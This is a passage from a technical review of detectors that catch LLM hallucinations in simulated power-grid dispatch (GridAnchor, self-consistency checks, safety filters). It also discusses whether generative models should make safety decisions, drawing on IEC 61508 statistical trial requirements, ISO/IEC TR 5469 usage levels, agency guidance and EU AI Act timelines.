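GridAnchor scored higher than the autoencoder, the best ordinary baseline, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance on 52 test days. GridAnchor also had an advantage because its training labels reflected the tolerances, which set how large an error had to be to count as a hallucination. Without the tolerances, the self-consistency check, which compares each agent with retrained copies or repeated samples, also flagged messages whose errors were too small to count. Once Bahi and Masrur supplied the tolerances, the check scored higher than GridAnchor, though that difference could also be chance.

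GridAnchor is clearly better on the dispatcher's orders, which matter most for safety. With its threshold set to flag 1% of messages without hallucinations, it caught 81.4% of all hallucinated messages. If 3.7% of messages were hallucinated, about three-quarters of its flags would be correct.

These figures exclude the errors that the agents made on their own. When Bahi and Masrur included them, GridAnchor's figure fell to 0.457 and the autoencoder's to 0.489. This is a serious limitation, because all the errors on a real feeder would be of this kind.

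### What it prevented

In the runs where orders controlled the simulated feeder, no bus left the voltage band with GridAnchor in place. GridAnchor repeated the dispatcher's query in 18.9% of the steps and repaired the order in 6.4%. The table gives averages over three runs of the same 16 days. Every detector was used with the same re-query and repair steps.

| Protection | Bus-steps outside the band | Hallucinated orders carried out | Energy curtailed |
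|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional bad-data test | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 MWh |
| Digital twin | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 MWh |
| Self-consistency | 0.0009% | 0.3 | 40.1 MWh |
| Autoencoder | 0.0119% | 6.3 | 38.8 MWh |
| Safety filter on every order, no detector | 0% | 0 | 50.0 MWh |
| GridAnchor | 0% | 0 | 32.7 MWh |

The bad-data test and the digital twin came very close to GridAnchor. Their 0.0002% is about one bus outside the band for 15 minutes across all three runs, and they curtailed slightly less than GridAnchor did. The digital twin had the worst overall detection score but let no hallucinated order through. The autoencoder had nearly the best score and let through about six per run, so a buyer who ranked these checks by detection score would have picked the wrong one. The twin presumably does well because the errors it can find are the ones that change the voltage.

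Filtering every order was as safe as GridAnchor but curtailed about 50% more energy. The dispatcher had learned to run the feeder up to 1.046 p.u., and the filter's margin lowers the ceiling to about 1.043, so the filter probably trimmed many orders that were already safe. Operating costs over the 16 days were €52,600 with the filter and €45,100 with GridAnchor. Some utilities might pay the extra €7,500 to avoid training and recalibrating a detector.

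These results all come from simulation, and the same simulator produced GridAnchor's training labels and tested the repaired orders. On a second feeder, GridAnchor scored 0.719 without retraining, while a self-consistency check fitted to that feeder scored 0.783.

### Errors that leave little trace

GridAnchor caught only 26.9% of the load errors that the forecaster made by itself. The feeder's loads average about 110 kW each at their peak, so a forecast for a typical load counts as a hallucination when it is off by roughly 11 kW. The substation meter's error is about 0.5%, or 50 kW at a flow of 10 MW. The error from a single bad forecast can't be distinguished from the meter's own error, and it barely changes the voltages.

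Stale messages were even harder to detect, with a score of 0.224. Voltages from an hour ago are consistent with each other because they were all true at the same moment. Unless the load or the wind has changed a lot since then, they also differ from the current readings by no more than a normal error. Slow drift also stays within normal error early on. GridAnchor could learn to recognise drift from examples, but when Bahi and Masrur removed drift from the training data, its score on drift fell from 0.902 to 0.237.

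GridAnchor also flags far too many sound claims when an error is present. The share of false flags was supposed to average at most 10%, but it was 10.7% in steps without a planted error and 46.8% in steps with one. A bad value disturbs the residuals at neighbouring buses, so the sound claims there no longer resemble those used for calibration.

The 46.8% average understates how often the flags are wrong, because it counts steps with no flags as zero. In steps where GridAnchor flagged anything, on average 85% of the flagged claims were sound. These false flags do little damage inside GridAnchor, because its replacement for a sound value stays close to the original. But an engineer who used the flags to find the faulty value would mostly be checking sound ones.

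### Robots and plants

Robot designers use similar checks. Du and Chan describe a drone system in which an LLM proposes waypoints and an optimiser corrects them. They also describe a robot monitor that translates the user's safety rules into formal logic and blocks any action that would break one. Other planners use the same kind of calibration as GridAnchor's p-values to decide when the LLM is too uncertain and should defer. Their survey does not report how many dangerous actions any of these checks prevented.

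The best plant results are still those from the simulated reactor and distillation column, where three of the four LLMs, with a check on their actions, prevented most of the stoppages. The feeder runs separate the check's contribution from the LLM's more clearly. Hospitals have long used dose limits and interaction warnings, but a comparable test of these checks would have to insert errors into an AI scribe's drafts and follow them through the order software to a simulated patient.

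### A check needs information of its own

Suppose a model claims the value v + e, where v is the truth and e is the model's error. A check compares the claim with a reference that has an error of its own, v + e′. The difference is

(v + e) − (v + e′) = e − e′.

If a model's claim and the reference value it is checked against contain the same error, the difference between them is zero and the claim passes, however large the error. A check can help only where it uses information that the model's error did not corrupt.

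If an AI scribe records a patient's weight as 80 kg instead of 60 kg, a check that uses the recorded weight can approve a dose that is too high. At 5 mg per kilogram, the order software calculates a dose of 400 mg and compares it with a maximum of 480 mg, based on a limit of 6 mg per kilogram. The dose passes, though the true maximum for this patient is 360 mg. The arithmetic and the per-kilogram limit are correct, but the software applies them to the wrong weight. Reading the weight directly from the ward's scales would catch the error.

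Checks that use an LLM to review an LLM's output are especially likely to miss an error because the check repeats it. *VeriSimpl* (2026) compares a generated optimisation program with the LLM's reasoning about simplified versions of the problem. In the rare cases where a wrong program passed, the main cause was a misreading of the problem description that affected both the program and the reasoning.

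A time stamp that the meter attaches to each reading is easy to add and would expose many of the stale values that GridAnchor's neural network misses, provided that software rather than the LLM copies it into the message. The LLM can put the current time next to an hour-old voltage. For forecasts, Bahi and Masrur suggest adding the self-consistency check to GridAnchor's physical residuals, because each detects errors that the other tends to miss. They haven't yet tested the combination, and it would still miss the natural load errors that the retrained forecasters share.

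## Whether generative models should make safety decisions

When the pressure in a chemical reactor gets too high, a trip system independent of the normal controls shuts the reactor down. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries advised against giving decisions like this to an LLM.

### The agencies' advice

In their guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partners write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". The advice is in a table of risks in the guidance, which NSA (2025) announced on 3 December. The agencies reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself, and that a hallucination would give operators false information. They cite no experiment or error rate, so this is a professional judgement, and following it is voluntary.

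The warning doesn't cover all machine learning, since the same guidance lists predictive models that help local controllers keep equipment in a known safe state. The agencies don't define a safety decision, but a sensible reading is any decision that determines whether, when or at what limit a protective action happens. A maintenance schedule usually isn't a safety decision, but it is if it covers a reactor's pressure relief valve.

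The agencies' advice on human intervention depends on what the AI can do. If it only makes recommendations, operators can put them through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If it acts on the process directly, a problem can grow before anyone notices. The agencies therefore want safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. For example, an LLM could set a reactor's target temperature anywhere between 340 and 350 degrees on its own but would need an engineer's approval to set it to 355.

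They recommend that the plant fall back to conventional automation or manual control when the AI's performance drops below set thresholds. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, adds a commercial reason to keep manual operation possible, since an AI product could become unavailable overnight. (Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial plants.) A fallback works well when the AI stops or visibly gets worse, but it is much less useful against a single confident wrong answer, because the measured performance may not change until the damage is done.

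The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. If data has to reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfers through audited staging areas. These measures are mainly meant to keep attackers out of the plant, but they also limit the effects of hallucinations, because a model with no connection into the plant can't write a setpoint. An operator can still act on the model's false advice, and exporting data in batches makes stale readings more likely.

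### The argument for exclusion

The agencies' reasons fit into an argument with four premises:

- A wrong safety decision can do severe harm.
- Nobody can show that an LLM's error rate is low enough for such decisions.
- Some of its errors would escape detection until it was too late to act.
- Safer ways to make these decisions exist.

If all four are true, an LLM adds an unnecessary risk to the plant. The argument depends only on whether anybody can show that hallucination is rare enough, not on whether it is inevitable.

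How rare errors must be depends on the harm they cause. Suppose an LLM decides when to shut down a plant, and each decision saves €10,000 on average by avoiding needless shutdowns, but a wrong one causes €100 million of damage. If the LLM is wrong once in 10,000 decisions, the damage cancels out the savings, not counting injuries.

The best objection to this premise is that withholding a model can also do severe harm. In Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed dangerous faults that a fixed table of rules usually couldn't identify. An operator who faces such a fault without that diagnosis may make the fault worse.

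Operators can still see an LLM's diagnosis when the LLM is excluded from the decision, so most of the benefit remains. But this argument is weaker in an emergency. The trials of automation bias suggest that an operator with thirty seconds to act may simply follow the LLM's recommendation, in which case the LLM has in effect made the decision. Operators can treat the recommendation as advice only if they have time to check it and something to check it against.

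### Safety levels and the 30,000 trials

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. It gives each safety function, such as the pressure trip, a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which limits how often the function may fail dangerously. The limit applies to each demand (each time the function has to act) for functions that act only when something goes wrong, and to each hour for functions that run all the time.

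Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, calculates how much failure-free experience would support each limit with 95% confidence:

| Level | Failures per demand, fewer than | Clean demands needed | Failures per hour, fewer than | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
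| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The calculation is short. If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim that the true rate is below p with 95% confidence, a clean run has to be unlikely at p, with a chance of no more than 5%:

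(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For p = 1/10,000 and 95% confidence, n is 29,956, or about 30,000 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, n rises to about 46,000. If one trial fails, 95% confidence requires about 47,000 trials.

Three hundred million hours is about 34,000 years, which is too long to test one machine for the top level. But 30,000 demands is feasible in a simulator. If each trial takes a minute, one copy of a model can finish in three weeks. For an LLM, running enough trials is therefore less of an obstacle than ensuring that they count as valid evidence.

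Claude Sonnet 5 had 39 clean runs on Alhazmi's plant. If each run counted as an independent demand, the total would just clear the 30 needed for SIL 1. However, the runs covered only 13 scenarios, each with three sets of measurement noise. If the noise hardly affected the outcome, the runs amount to 13 independent trials, which rule out only failure rates above about 21%.

Ladkin lists several other conditions, and LLMs meet some of them better than others:

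- The software has to start each trial from a known state. An LLM that gets a fresh prompt each time can do this, but an agent that remembers earlier conversations can't.
- The tester has to detect every failure, including ones that another fault hides. A simulator shows whether a vessel overflowed, but it may pass a wrong diagnosis that happened to do no harm.
- The inputs in the trials must have the same distribution as the inputs in service.

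Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that "the same" operating conditions must be identical, not just similar. They describe software whose critical function routinely fails in a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's operating records don't cover that mode, so a customer whose use matched the records in every other respect could still get regular failures. In another case, developers were sure that their software didn't depend on satellite positioning, but the software stopped working properly when assessors switched on a jammer.

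The third condition can easily fail in a control room. Suppose a model passes 30,000 trials, and then the utility connects a large battery that causes a new kind of fault. If that fault accounts for one demand in 1,000 and the model gets half of those wrong, it now fails on five in every 10,000 demands. The trials could not reveal this problem because none of them included the new fault.

### Why better models don't settle it

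The strongest objection to the premise about error rates is that models are improving quickly. A model that fails too often this year may well be good enough in two years, but each improved version would need new trials. Trial results apply only to the exact program tested. A vendor's update makes it a different program, and so can a new prompt, a different sampling temperature or an extra tool. An update may fix many errors and still introduce a serious one, and the old trials can't rule that out.

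The operator could run a fixed copy of the model on site. This keeps the test result valid for longer, but the operator misses later improvements to the model, and the plant can still change.

With a good simulator, a utility could rerun all 30,000 trials after each update. That would be a real improvement on current practice, though Ladkin and Littlewood warn that statistics alone rarely give enough confidence in safety software. Assessors usually also need to know how the software works, which they can learn for an interlock program by reading its code. Nobody can read an LLM's parameters in that way.

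The premise therefore holds for now, but only as a claim about missing evidence, not as proof that every LLM errs more than once in 10,000 decisions on every narrow task.

### Filters, people and conventional software

A safety filter seems to address the worry about detection because it limits the effect of any order, however wrong. When Bahi and Masrur filtered every order on their simulated feeder, every voltage stayed within its allowed range.

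In that design, though, the filter makes the safety decision, and engineers can test it without trusting the LLM. The objection therefore supports using LLMs near equipment, but not for safety decisions. A filter also needs a limit that engineers can write as a formula. It can keep a voltage below 1.05 p.u., but it can't check whether a repair crew has left the line before somebody closes the breaker.

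One objection to the claim that safer means exist is that people and conventional software also err. No plant requires an operator to complete 30,000 trials without a failure. As Ladkin notes, IEC 61508 doesn't set a numerical target for software either. It recommends development methods instead, because it treats software faults as design mistakes, not random failures. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the target for a safety function still applies to the software that performs it, but they know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately shown that software met its target.

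The usual alternative is less proven than its reputation suggests, which is a problem for those who want to exclude generative models from safety decisions. But a program like the heater interlock is easier to check than a generative model, because it doesn't change after engineers approve it. A mechanical relief valve doesn't use alarm logs, so it avoids errors in interpreting them. Operators do make mistakes, which is one reason plants also fit automatic trips.

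The argument for excluding generative models from safety decisions is weakest where no conventional alternative exists. A simple automatic trip can't diagnose an unfamiliar fault that sets off twelve alarms, and no equivalent exists for most hospital diagnoses. In those cases the choice is between a person alone and a person with a model, so trials of AI advice are a better guide than the general argument for exclusion.

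### What the safety standards allow

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals with AI in safety systems. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It points out that mature safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it, then proposes classifying AI by how close it is to the safety function. The LLM examples here are invented.

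| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example with an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system | It decides whether to trip the reactor |
| B | Used only to develop the safety system | It drafts the interlock program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | It chooses setpoints, which changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | It reads exported data and has no connection back |

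A second scale sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing safety standards. For class II, they can identify the extra methods needed. For class III, no known methods reduce risk enough at levels A, B or C. At level D, the ordinary safety concepts apply to all three classes.

According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall into class II or III. A general-purpose LLM seems to belong in class III, at least until somebody can specify and verify the behaviour it needs for a particular safety task. As a class III technology, it would be acceptable only at level D.

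That may be too strict for level B. If an LLM drafts an interlock and engineers check the finished program against rules they wrote themselves, the program's safety depends more on the check than on the LLM. The classification is also only an example in a technical report and is not binding.

A revision of IEC 61508 uses the same classes. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I software, and class II software that also meets the requirements of a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, a SIL can apply only to the hardware that runs the software. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the new edition as expected in early 2027, so the 2010 edition remains current. According to BSI, the companion document will also cover conventional safety functions that protect a system containing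 AI, an arrangement close to what many control engineers already propose.

### A slow supervisor above a certified controller

Du and Chan argue for a position between excluding LLMs and giving them direct control. In their proposal, the LLM is a slow supervisor above a fast, certified controller and "never replaces the lower-level controller". They base this limit on what engineers can currently prove, and they discuss what theory would have to achieve before an LLM could join the fast loop.

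They mainly claim that guarantees get weaker as the LLM gets closer to that loop, and illustrate this with three systems. They credit LLM4PLC with proof-level guarantees because it works offline and its output is verified before use. SayCan proposes tasks for a robot and checks them against a learned estimate of what the robot can do, which gives some assurance while it runs. RT-2 outputs robot actions directly and has essentially no formal guarantee.

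The ranking is sensible, but "proof-level" describes the checking method more than the code. When Chen and colleagues reran LLM4PLC without its formal checking, about a quarter of its programs were wrong.

If the LLM can change the fast controller's gain, the controller has to be certified for every gain the LLM may send. In the self-heating reactor, a gain of 3 was safe but a gain of 0.3 wasn't. If the LLM can also raise the trip limit, it is making safety decisions, even if the designers don't call them that.

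Even with a fixed limit, a bad supervisor can make dangerous failures more frequent by making the trip act more often. Suppose the trip fails once in 1,000 demands. If it has to act once every ten years, a dangerous failure happens about once in 10,000 years. If the LLM chooses poor setpoints and drives the reactor to the limit every month, the trip has to act 12 times a year, and a dangerous failure happens about once in 83 years, even though the trip is just as reliable on each demand.

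This is the indirect effect that separates level C from level D. A designer who wants the LLM at level D has to stop it from increasing the number of demands, for instance by confining the setpoint to a range that can't bring the reactor near its limit. This makes the LLM less useful as a supervisor, because it can't move the plant far in an unusual situation, which is when its reasoning might help most. The trade-off seems reasonable for routine optimisation.

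### Legal duties

In the European Union, the most relevant rules don't apply yet. The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Its preamble explains that the technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing products were late. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

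Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems. Addleshaw Goddard lists AI safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, water and heating among them.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, written after the political agreement in May, includes medical devices here.

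Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), machinery is treated separately, and the European Commission is to add requirements for high-risk AI safety components to the machinery law itself.

Medical devices are already regulated before the later date in 2028, because the AI Act applies alongside the product's own safety law. Anyone who provides or uses AI professionally also already has a milder duty to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI.

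The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. According to its preamble, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience don't qualify. Cuatrecasas reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, classification depends on the intended purpose, and having a human in the loop doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* mentions a further exception for systems that pose no significant risk.

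Two products with the same model could therefore face different rules. If one vendor sells the model to prevent overloads, it may count as high-risk even though an operator approves every action. If another sells the same model as a convenient way to summarise alarms, it probably doesn't count, although a summary that leaves out an overheating transformer could cause the same accident. A regulator can establish intended purpose more easily than actual use, but the two can easily differ for generative models, because people can ask a chatbot to do things the vendor didn't intend.

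Kroposki describes a restriction on cloud services in NERC's grid standards for North America, but it affects only where a model may run. A model on the utility's own computers could comply and still output a false voltage value.

### Gartner's forecast for 2028

The research and advisory firm Gartner predicts in *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) that such a shutdown will happen by 2028.

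Gartner's forecast is about misconfiguration, a much wider category than hallucination. Its analyst Wam Voster gives a flawed update script and a misplaced decimal as possible causes, and both can be ordinary human mistakes. In the main example, a predictive model misclassifies demand as instability and cuts off whole regions. That model needn't be generative, so the forecast could come true without an LLM being involved.

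Gartner's announcement gives no probability, method or record of similar events, and refers clients to a separate report. It doesn't define how much of a service has to stop, or for how long, so people could disagree afterwards about whether the prediction was right. Gartner also assumes, in its example, that power networks already rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time. That is hard to reconcile with ERCOT's 2025 account, in which the tools in service were two forecasting programs. The forecast is best read as a warning and shouldn't count as evidence for or against the argument for exclusion.

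Gartner's recommendations, which don't depend on the date, are a digital twin for testing changes, live monitoring that can undo them, and an override that only authorised operators can use. The override needs the most care. Switching off an LLM that chooses a voltage target leaves the ordinary controller in charge. But if an AI controls the self-heating reactor directly, switching it off removes the cooling, and the temperature rises uncontrollably unless a conventional controller takes over at once.
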